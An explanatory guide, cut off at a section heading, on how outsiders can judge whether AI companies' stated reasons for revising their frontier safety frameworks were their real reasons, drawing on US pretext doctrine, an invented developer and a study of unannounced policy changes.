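# How to judge whether an AI developer's stated reasons for changing its safety policy were its real reasons

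## What safety frameworks promise, and what it means for a reason to be a pretext

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks from its advanced models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies revise these policies, sometimes dropping or softening promises, and usually publish an explanation. Outsiders then have to decide whether to believe it. Courts have long had to make similar judgments about the reasons employers and government agencies give, and their tests can be adapted to AI companies.

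Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, uses the same count in September 2026.

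### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule. The company describes a way a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that becomes a realistic worry. The company tests its models against this threshold, and if a model reaches it, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further.

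Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain automatic filters against dangerous use, control who can be exempted from the filters, keep trying to break the filters, and maintain a set of security measures. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". It will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans a release.

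In METR's count, nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment if safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development. These are the most expensive promises to keep, and often the least definite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%, though they allow that low scores may be natural in so young a field. They also found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big steps such as pausing development. A company can therefore weaken a commitment by changing a single verb, such as "must" to "may".

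All twelve frameworks allow for revisions, and each company decides on its own. California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require companies to explain changes, but not to get permission for them. Some companies revise often. Zhu counted nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's.

### Four ways a stated reason can relate to a decision

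Larkfield, an invented developer, promises in its framework that before it releases any model past its biological-weapons threshold, an outside laboratory will have thirty days to attack the safeguards. In March it deletes the promise and assigns the testing to its own staff. In its official account, meaning what a company publishes about a revision when it makes it, Larkfield gives one reason: the last three outside tests found nothing that its own testers had missed. Larkfield and a rival are both six weeks from a launch, and thirty days of outside testing would probably make Larkfield launch second.

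The stated reason may have been the operative reason, the one that led the decision-makers to act. In that case, Larkfield's executives read the three test reports, concluded that the tests were a waste of money, and would have dropped them even if no launch had been approaching.

The stated reason may have been true but incomplete. The executives did think the tests added little, but they also wanted to save the month the tests took. Perhaps neither reason would have been enough alone. The announcement included only the first, which sounds better.

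The executives may also have talked themselves into believing that the outside tests were useless. With the launch approaching, everyone at Larkfield had cause to hope so. In that case, the executives read the reports hoping to find the tests useless, consulted nobody likely to disagree, and were sincerely convinced. This is motivated reasoning, in which people honestly reach a conclusion because it suits their interests. If questioned under oath, these executives would repeat the explanation in the announcement, and they would not be lying.

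In the last version, the chief executive told the staff that the thirty days had to go and asked them to find a respectable argument, and they found the three test reports. The argument is a pretext because the people who put it forward knew it was not their reason and used it to hide the real one.

Even a good argument is a pretext if it wasn't the real reason for the decision. Larkfield's outside tests may really have been redundant, and an independent expert might have recommended dropping them. A weak argument doesn't prove pretext either, since people often act sincerely on weak arguments. The hidden motive also doesn't have to be shameful. In American employment law, where lawyers often argue about pretext, the hidden reason is typically unlawful, such as an employee's race. Larkfield's hidden motive, wanting to launch before a rival, was lawful and ordinary. Larkfield could have admitted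 it, and readers needed to know it.

The public sees the same announcement in all four cases. Mixed motives and self-deception are probably more common than outright pretext, and harder for outsiders to tell apart.

### A broken promise, a bad decision and a false explanation

Arguments about a revised framework often confuse three questions: whether the company broke a promise, whether the change was wise, and whether the company explained it truthfully. Any combination of answers is possible. If Larkfield had reserved the right to amend its framework, it may have broken no promise, made a sensible change, and lied about why. Another company might break a promise for a foolish reason and state that reason truthfully.

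Responses to Anthropic's revision of February 2026 show that people can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. The revision, version 3.0 of the RSP, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, called this a meaningful breaking of a promise, because Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP was binding. He also thought Anthropic was right to drop the commitment. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argued that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it, but that people who break promises should still answer for it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also mildly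 favoured the change. They were less critical of Anthropic over the promise, because an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional, but they agreed that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

Settling these questions would not show whether Anthropic's stated reasons were its real ones. Readers can easily assume that the explanation was honest because they think the change was wise, or dishonest because they feel betrayed, but neither inference is reliable.

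### Whose reasons are the company's reasons

A company has no mind, so "Larkfield's reason" has to mean the reason of the person who drafted the change, the chief executive who backed it or the board that approved it. Companies differ in who makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. At G42, an internal governance board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them. Microsoft commits only to a review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer before it adopts an update.

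These people may not all have had the same reason. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, acknowledges this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his post defending that version. He notes that people give different accounts of what changed. He says the post is his own account and the company's announcement is its leadership's, and that he believes both are honest.

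The reasons that should count are those of the people who could have stopped the change by refusing it. A drafter's reasons count only to the extent that those people adopted them. Suppose Larkfield's head of safety wrote a sincere memo about the redundant tests. The chief executive ignored it for a year, then took it up in the week the launch date slipped. The board read the memo and approved the change in good faith. The operative reason was still the launch, because without it the chief executive would have kept ignoring the memo. Whether the announcement was a pretext depends on what the chief executive knew about his own motives. Similarly, under American employment law, when a biased supervisor steers an unbiased superior into firing someone, the superior's good faith does not by itself clear the employer.

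This matters because outsiders tend to hear most from drafters, who know the details and are willing to discuss them, and least from boards. A frank and convincing post by a drafter is good evidence of what the drafter thought, but weaker evidence of why the board voted as it did.

### The objection that only the merits matter

Karnofsky writes that revisions like version 3.0 should get significant scrutiny, focused on the question "Are these changes good on the merits?", and that nobody should begin from a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He does not say that companies may give false reasons, but his position naturally suggests that the reasons don't matter. On that view, if Larkfield's outside tests caught nothing, the public is no less safe without them, whatever the chief executive had in mind.

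There are good reasons for this view. Companies write commitments years before they know what a dangerous model will look like, so some will turn out to be mistakes. If critics investigate a company's motives every time it corrects one, companies will learn to keep bad commitments, or to write vague ones that never need correcting. Motives are also hard to see, and investigating them takes time that critics could spend reading the new policy. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected this to happen with version 3, with very little discussion of whether it was a good policy with good consequences.

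The best reply is that a company's real reasons help predict what it will do next. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Habryka argued that the old RSP had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because it left out the most important condition, which was whether the company's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. If they did not, Habryka argued, they would change the policy. Mowshowitz concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". That is too strong, since California now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and breaking even a revisable promise has some consequences. Still, when a company can rewrite its promises, predicting what it will do requires knowing what motivates its leaders. Their explanation of the last change, if true, is some of the best evidence of that.

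Suppose an outside laboratory finds a flaw in the safeguards of one of Larkfield's rivals that the rival's own testers missed. Larkfield now has reason to bring back outside testing if it dropped it because it thought it was redundant. But if it dropped the testing for the sake of the launch, the executives will find another objection, and every remaining commitment that takes time, however sensible, is at risk before the next launch.

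The same holds for the reason Anthropic gives for its change, that a company which pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Someone who accepts the stated reason should expect Anthropic to keep that promise, because the reason for not pausing would no longer apply, while someone who suspects the real reason was revenue should not count on it.

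A judgement on the merits also depends on the company's honesty. Larkfield holds the three test reports, so an outsider who wants to know only whether the tests were redundant has to take Larkfield's word for what the reports contain, and must still ask whether Larkfield tells the truth about its decisions.

The objection does hold for a reader who can check the merits independently and has no stake in what the company does next. Williams and Freund come fairly close to reading this way. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they warmed to it on closer study, and they treated the loss of trust as a separate harm, which Anthropic may or may not repair by following through. But few outsiders can ignore what the company does next, because regulators, customers and prospective employees all rely on its remaining commitments.

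### What courts have that observers lack

A court hearing a case against Larkfield could order the company to hand over its emails, drafts and board minutes. Lawyers could question the chief executive under oath, where a deliberate lie is a crime. The company would also have to explain itself. In an American discrimination case, for example, the employer must give a lawful reason once the employee has made an initial case, and a federal agency must generally defend a decision on the reasons it gave at the time.

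An outside observer cannot compel Larkfield to provide evidence, and Larkfield can ignore every question with little consequence. The observer has to rely on the successive versions of the framework, the official account, interviews, the occasional former employee, the conduct of rival companies, and the dates of events. Conclusions from this record will be weaker than a court's, but unlike a court, which has to decide for one side, an observer can answer that the evidence does not settle the question.

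Using that record, the observer first establishes what changed and then what explanation the company gave at the time. The observer next asks whether the stated reasons could support the change at all, and decides who has to prove what. The remaining steps are to check the reasons against each other and against similar decisions, examine the timing and procedure, and finally weigh the evidence and give a verdict, stating how uncertain it is.

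## Step one: establish what changed before asking why

Nobody can judge a company's reason for a change without knowing what it changed, and the company's announcement doesn't reliably show that. Suppose Larkfield's new framework weakens eleven commitments, but its official account discusses only one of them, the thirty days of outside testing. Readers who start from the account will argue about whether the outside tests were redundant and never hear of the other ten changes. The observer should compare the old and new frameworks before reading the explanation. Zhu developed a systematic way to do this and used it to measure how much change companies leave out of their accounts.

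### Collecting the versions

The observer should first save a copy of both versions of the policy, with the date and web address of each, because companies do not always keep old versions online. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of the RSP since 2023 on its policy page, but it has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for complying with California's law. Its list of changes to that framework is still public, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot check this against the withdrawn versions.

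Companies also sometimes replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed links, spelling or layout, but in March 2025 Meta reposted version 1.1 of its framework with two material changes, so copies downloaded in February and April would contain different promises. One change narrowed the scope of the whole framework from models that match or exceed the best existing ones to only those that exceed them.

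To guard against this, Zhu recorded a hash of every file, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file. When a company no longer hosted a version, Zhu looked for it in the Internet Archive, and never assumed that a gap in the numbering meant a version had existed.

### Tracing each commitment

The next step is to list every commitment in the old version. Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if its subject is the company or one of its officers and its verb is something like "will", "intend", "aim" or "may". A present-tense description of what the company does also counts, because "we test every model" amounts to a promise when it appears in a policy. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not count.

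For each commitment in the old version, the observer looks for the passage in the new version that covers the same thing, which may be reworded or moved. The commitment is retained if it requires the same of the company, strengthened if it requires more, and weakened if it requires less. It is removed if nothing corresponds to it, and relocated if it now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Finally, the observer rereads the new version for commitments with no counterpart in the old one, which count as added. Zhu codes a commitment as weakened if it gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

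A relocated commitment is easy to miss because the words are still in the policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP has a table with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. Anthropic explained that it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own, so a safeguard that appears only among them is no longer a promise.

Zhu calls a policy change material if it affects at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, suppose Larkfield had promised: "Before we release any model past our biological-weapons threshold, an outside laboratory will attack the safeguards for thirty days. We will publish its findings, and we will not release the model until we have fixed the flaws." Larkfield could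 weaken this promise by changing any one of the six.

| What changes | Old wording | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "any model" | "any new flagship model" |
| Threshold or trigger | "past our biological-weapons threshold" | "well past our biological-weapons threshold" |
| Actor | "an outside laboratory" | "our testing team" |
| Strength of obligation | "will attack the safeguards" | "may attack the safeguards" |
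| Disclosure | "publish its findings" | "share its findings with our board" |
| Consequence | "will not release the model until we have fixed the flaws" | "will consider the flaws before release" |

Larkfield changed the actor when it gave the testing to its own staff. The right code is "weakened", because some testing remains, although critics would probably say Larkfield scrapped the commitment.

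If a company promises to test for several dangers, "including" cyberattacks, Zhu treats each listed item as part of the promise, so dropping one is a material change. If the company introduces the list with "for example", Zhu treats the items as illustrations, so dropping one doesn't change the promise.

### Checking the changes against the company's account

For each material change, the observer then asks whether someone who read only the company's account would know that the commitment changed and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it, the change is partly announced. If the account mentions neither the commitment nor its group, the change is silent.

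Version 3.0 of the RSP has examples of all three. Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights, the files that make up the model, in certain circumstances. Zhu, fairly generously, counts this as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was loosening its unilateral commitments as a group, though it never mentioned this one. The old policy also required a full assessment of a model once it had improved by a set amount. Anthropic's account gave the new schedule, a risk report every three to six months, but didn't mention that the old trigger had gone, so this change was partly announced. Anthropic also stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Its account doesn't mention this, so the change was silent.

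Only the company's own publications count as its account, so Karnofsky's personal post about version 3.0 does not. But the observer has to check all of them before calling a change silent. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Anthropic did not flag this in its version history but discussed it in a redline on the same page, and Lovely updated the article to say so. Anthropic also pointed out that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic had therefore weakened the promise without removing it, and disclosed the change, though not in the most obvious place.

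Zhu combines the codes into a silent revision rate, which has a strict form and a lenient one:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 31% if they are not (the lenient rate). Someone who read only Anthropic's account could therefore identify about a third of the changes and would get a hint of another third.

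### Three changes that the accounts missed

The first RSP, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler interim measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu codes this as a silent weakening, but Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the company as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

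That description was partly true. Version 2.0's table of contents lists a section on restricting deployment and further scaling. Version 2.2, which kept the "act promptly" wording, still contained a promise to pause training in one situation, when a new model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place. So the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was already narrower than the one it had made in 2023. It would be wrong to record the 2024 change as a removal, but anyone relying on the announcement would think the commitment had not changed.

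OpenAI's first framework included a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The 2025 version has only a clause that lets OpenAI decide when to use outside evaluators. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this change.

Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu codes the change as partly announced. Without the dates, nobody can say what rate counts as normal, even if "e.g. 2x" was only an illustration, as the company could argue. The threshold also used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, but now covers only one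 that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the new wording would let a company wait until the acceleration had happened.

### How much change companies leave out

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found, and whatever each company published about its revisions. Seven companies had revised their frameworks at least once. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The companies had published accounts of the revisions for eight of those pairs.

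| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
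| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Across these eight pairs, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. There is nothing to compare its changes with, so it has no silent revision rate, and an observer has no stated reason to test.

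Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Companies also added 173 commitments, so this does not mean that the frameworks mostly shrank. With those additions included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings on the strict reading, at 70% against 52%. On the lenient reading the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that chance alone would easily produce (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). So companies mention the general area of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they are less likely to make clear what they changed when it is a weakening.

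A long explanation can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, at over 14,000 words, but left out two-thirds of the changes on the strict reading. Anthropic (2026) accurately introduced its announcement as a discussion of "some of the thinking behind the changes". Stelling and colleagues treat this revision as a good example because it shows that a company can explain itself at length. They found that xAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, had weakened commitments without clear justification. In August 2025, for instance, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Without a changelog and reasons, they argue, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Both the criticism and the praise of version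 3.0 are fair, because Anthropic explained its biggest change thoroughly but did not list the rest.

A redline is the most reliable account of what changed, because it shows every edit. Anthropic has published one for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. Even with a redline, an observer still has to decide which edits matter. In its website note on version 3.1, Anthropic described two clarifications, which it said did not significantly change the policy, and "smaller edits for style and clarity". Zhu traced that revision separately and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three.

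### How far to trust these figures

Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and other runs of Claude models checked its reliability. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study, so a Claude model might read Anthropic's accounts more charitably than other companies'. The totals show no obvious sign of this, since Anthropic's two revisions come to 62% on the strict reading and the other companies' come to 66%, but there is no independent coding to compare them with. Zhu has published the coding materials, so another researcher could repeat the exercise with human coders or another company's model.

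The coders agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced, mainly because they drew the line between "announced" and "partly announced" in different places. The strict reading and the finding that companies are quieter about weakenings both depend on that line, so that finding is less secure than the overall 64%, which barely moved when the coders changed. The lenient rate is also unstable, having fallen from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases.

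The rates also depend on how finely the observer divides the text. If a company mentions a group of commitments only vaguely, splitting one of them into three turns one unannounced change into three. When Zhu counted by section instead of by commitment, the strict rate fell to 49%. Nobody has done the same count for comparable documents such as banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals, so no one knows whether 64% is unusually high.

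The list of changes is more useful than the averages for judging a single company. Anyone can check whether OpenAI's changelog mentions government access by reading its twelve items.

### Changes that a comparison of texts will miss

A company can change what a commitment means without editing it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and apparent violations in a public tracker called the Watchtower. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) describes several of its cases. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. The text had not changed, but the rule now covered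 fewer models than most readers would have expected. In June 2026, Zhu found, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, without explanation. An observer who compared only the texts would date the weakening to June 2026, ten months after xAI first declined to apply the rule.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a company has abandoned a promise because it has removed the text. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had taken down voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder, said that the company still intended to honour them. Stelling and colleagues similarly point out that a company may simplify its public framework while tightening its internal practice.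 The comparison establishes what a company has promised in public, so the observer needs other evidence to find out what it does.

### Why silence does not show motive

Zhu explicitly declines to conclude that a company is hiding something when it weakens its safety policy without saying so, and considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations.

One possible explanation for silent revisions is structural secrecy, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation with specialised departments, nobody knows everything that is happening. If so, the people who write a changelog record the changes they set out to make but miss smaller ones made along the way. Larkfield's policy team might decide to simplify the chapter on testing, describe it that way in the changelog, and never notice that the simplification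 had removed a deadline.

The other is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from how it actually works. Such an organisation has an incentive to advertise the commitments it adds and say little about those it loosens.

Structural secrecy should leave gaps in the account, but only decoupling gives a reason to expect weakenings to go missing more often than strengthenings. Zhu concludes that the difference on the strict reading fits decoupling better. But that difference nearly disappears on the lenient reading, so the evidence for decoupling is fairly weak. Even if decoupling is the right explanation, no one need have decided to conceal anything. The people who write changelogs may be proudest of what they have added and write most clearly about that.

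Outsiders can also find changes that a developer doesn't mention, since the new text is public and people read it. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of version 2.0, one reader complained that the decision to require new safeguards now rested on personal judgement instead of evaluations specified in advance.

If Larkfield's account of the revision left out ten weakened commitments, the observer can send Larkfield the old and new wording side by side and ask why it made each change and why it didn't mention the change. Larkfield may have good answers, but the observer should record them separately from the reasons it published with the revision, because it gave them only when asked.

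## Step two: fix the explanation the company gave at the time

Once critics attack Larkfield's explanation, Larkfield has an incentive to improve it. By then it knows which arguments have failed and which facts have come out, so it can choose a reason that accounts for both. Since the 1940s, American courts have handled the same problem with government agencies by judging an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time. An observer cannot enforce that rule against a company, but can write down the company's original explanation before looking at any later one.

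### How the courts arrived at the rule

The rule takes its name from *SEC v. Chenery*, which reached the Supreme Court twice. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order that stopped them from exchanging those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It based the order on court rulings about managers' duties, which it believed were settled law. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's expertise justified it, but the Court would not consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on its expertise when it made the order. The SEC then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time on the basis of its own experience. The Court upheld that decision in 1947.

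In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without explaining his decision. Congress allowed such routes only where there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. When residents sued, the government produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected them as after-the-fact rationalisations and sent the case back for a judge to review the material the Secretary had when he decided. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Court added that officials who have stated their decisive reason may expand on it later but may not supply a new one.

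Much of the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) depended on whether the government had expanded on its original reason or supplied a new one. The case concerned DACA, a programme that gave about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation for two years at a time and let them work. In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the Department of Homeland Security that DACA was unlawful. The next day Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, ended it in a memo that gave illegality as the only reason.

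In April 2018 a federal judge ruled that Duke had not explained her decision fully enough and gave the department ninety days to provide a fuller explanation. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, could elaborate on Duke's reason, or she could follow the procedure for a new decision and end DACA for any reasons she liked. In June she wrote that she "declined to disturb" Duke's decision. She gave three reasons: that DACA was unlawful, that its legality was doubtful enough to justify ending it even if it was lawful, and that it was bad policy, partly because relief for a whole class of people should come from Congress.

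By five votes to four, the Court held that only the first reason counted. Nielsen had chosen to defend Duke's decision, so she had to defend it on Duke's grounds, and Duke had not mentioned policy. Legal doubt was closer to what Duke had written, but the Court treated it as a separate reason because an agency that merely has doubts about a programme can choose to leave it alone, while one that finds it illegal presumably has to act. The Court then cancelled Duke's decision because her reasoning had overlooked important parts of the problem. Everyone agreed that the department could still end DACA by making a new decision.

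### What the rule is for

The older cases rested on the idea that Congress had given certain decisions to agencies, so judges should not uphold those decisions on grounds the agencies had never adopted. That rationale fits *Regents* badly, because Nielsen ran the agency. Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, argues that the Court gave the rule a new main purpose, to make officials answer to the public for their reasons. The Court also wanted to keep out reasons invented for litigation and to spare everyone from having to respond to reasons that kept changing. Eidelson had represented some of the people challenging the decision, so he is not neutral, but his account of the events explains why the timing mattered.

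In 2017 the administration insisted the law required it to end DACA. According to reporting that Eidelson cites, Duke did not want her name on the policy arguments some of her colleagues were pressing. Nine months later Nielsen wrote in a memo that she would end DACA whether or not the courts upheld it. Eidelson searched a database of nearly 3,000 American newspapers for coverage from the following week and found no mention of the memo. Outside court, Nielsen and the Attorney General kept giving the legal reason. If the Court had accepted the policy reasons, the administration would have won on grounds it had hardly defended in public.

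This history also makes the rule harder to use as a test of sincerity. People in the administration held the policy objections before Duke wrote her memo, so the reasons that came late were not simply invented for the lawsuit. Decision-makers may have a reason from the start but prefer not to announce it until later, in which case the original explanation is the misleading one. An observer who has fixed the original explanation knows what the company asked people to believe, but still has to find out whether it was true.

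### Is the rule an empty ritual?

Justice Kavanaugh, in a partial dissent, thought the rule should stop lawyers from inventing reasons but not stop an agency head from explaining the agency's position. He saw little sense in ignoring a Cabinet secretary's explanation and then asking the same department for another. He predicted that the department would relabel Nielsen's memo and that the only practical result would be "some delay". The majority answered that the reasons came too late, regardless of who gave them.

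Kavanaugh's prediction was wrong. Eidelson notes that after the ruling the administration did not stick to the substance of Nielsen's memo, and DACA survived. This suggests that officials may hesitate to act on a reason once they have to defend it openly as their own, though it is only one case and an election was a few months away. The department took the second option in a later case. After a judge cancelled its first attempt to end a policy of making some asylum seekers wait in Mexico, it issued a new decision in October 2021. Eidelson argued in *Brief of Professor Benjamin Eidelson as Amicus Curiae in Support of Reversal* that this was a new action and not a late excuse for the old one, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2022.

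Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, complain instead that courts look for an agency's reasons in too few places. Congress asked agencies to publish only a "concise general statement" with each new rule. Judges rely on these statements so heavily that agencies now try to answer every conceivable criticism in them. In 2023 the SEC published 179 pages of justification for 30 pages of rules and forms on share buybacks, and a court still faulted it for ignoring comments and analysing the costs badly. Phillips and Moffa believe that the SEC could easily have answered these criticisms from its internal documents. They would let agencies use memos, emails and even sworn statements to show what their reasons were at the time. Sidney Shapiro and Richard Murphy, whom they discuss, would also accept reasons that an agency first raises in court.

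The proposal to admit internal documents is sensible for companies. Larkfield should not lose credit just because its announcement was short. If it later publishes a February email in which its executives discuss the redundant tests, the observer should treat it as evidence from February. But Larkfield chooses which emails to publish, and an executive's later recollection of what he thought in February is not a document from February. Even a genuine email shows only what the executives thought, not that Larkfield told anyone else.

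### What carries over to a private company

Congress has not delegated any decision to Larkfield, so the division of labour between agencies and courts does not apply here. No judge will restore the thirty days of outside testing just because Larkfield explained their removal badly. An observer also has no good ground for excluding a late reason altogether, as the Court did with Nielsen's, since Larkfield may have left it out to keep the announcement short or to protect a customer's secrets.

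The concern about accountability does apply here. People pay most attention to a revision when it appears, so a reason that Larkfield gives to one reporter four months later will reach few of the people who accepted or rejected the first one. The suspicion of reasons produced for an argument also applies, since anyone who explains a decision after a challenge knows which objections the explanation has to answer. A late reason is therefore weaker evidence of what motivated the decision-makers, unless a document from before the challenge supports it.

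Larkfield has the same two options as Nielsen. It can expand on its original reason, or announce that it has reconsidered and is keeping the change for a new reason. The second option is respectable, but the observer should treat it as a new decision with its own date, and should not use the new reason to explain the old decision.

### Building the file

The observer should first establish when the company adopted the change, when it announced it, and when someone first challenged it in public. The file should include every explanation from around the time of the announcement: the company's post, the changelog, any introduction to the new version, statements by the board, and interviews that executives gave in the same week. Each entry should record the exact words, the date, the speaker's position, and whether the speaker was answering a critic. The observer should save a copy of each page,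 as with the frameworks themselves.

The official account belongs under a separate heading from the interviews. If Larkfield's chief executive tells a podcast that week that the company also needed to launch sooner, that is good evidence that he had this reason at the time. But an observer who merges the two sources will miss that Larkfield left this reason out of its official account.

The observer can then sort each later statement into one of three types. An elaboration gives more detail or evidence for a reason already in the file. An addition keeps the old reason and adds a new one, and a replacement drops the old reason for a new one. Larkfield's original reason was that the last three outside tests had found nothing its own testers had missed.

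| What Larkfield says later | How to sort it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Here are the three reports. Every flaw in them was already on our list." | Elaboration | It supplies evidence for the original reason. |
| "Giving outsiders access was also a security risk." | Addition | The original reason still stands, but Larkfield had not mentioned security. |
| "The outside tests were useful, but we could no longer spare the month." | Replacement | Larkfield no longer maintains that the tests were redundant. |

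Some additions sound like elaborations. If Larkfield says it could spend the testing budget better elsewhere, that seems close to saying the tests were redundant. The Court's treatment of legal doubt in *Regents* suggests telling them apart by asking whether the new reason could still hold if the old one were false. Larkfield might have better uses for the money even if the outside tests had found a serious flaw, so the budget reason is an addition.

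These labels don't show whether the company was honest. People often remember a second reason when someone questions the first. A replacement needs more explanation, because the company has withdrawn the reason it originally gave.

### When an employee explains the change

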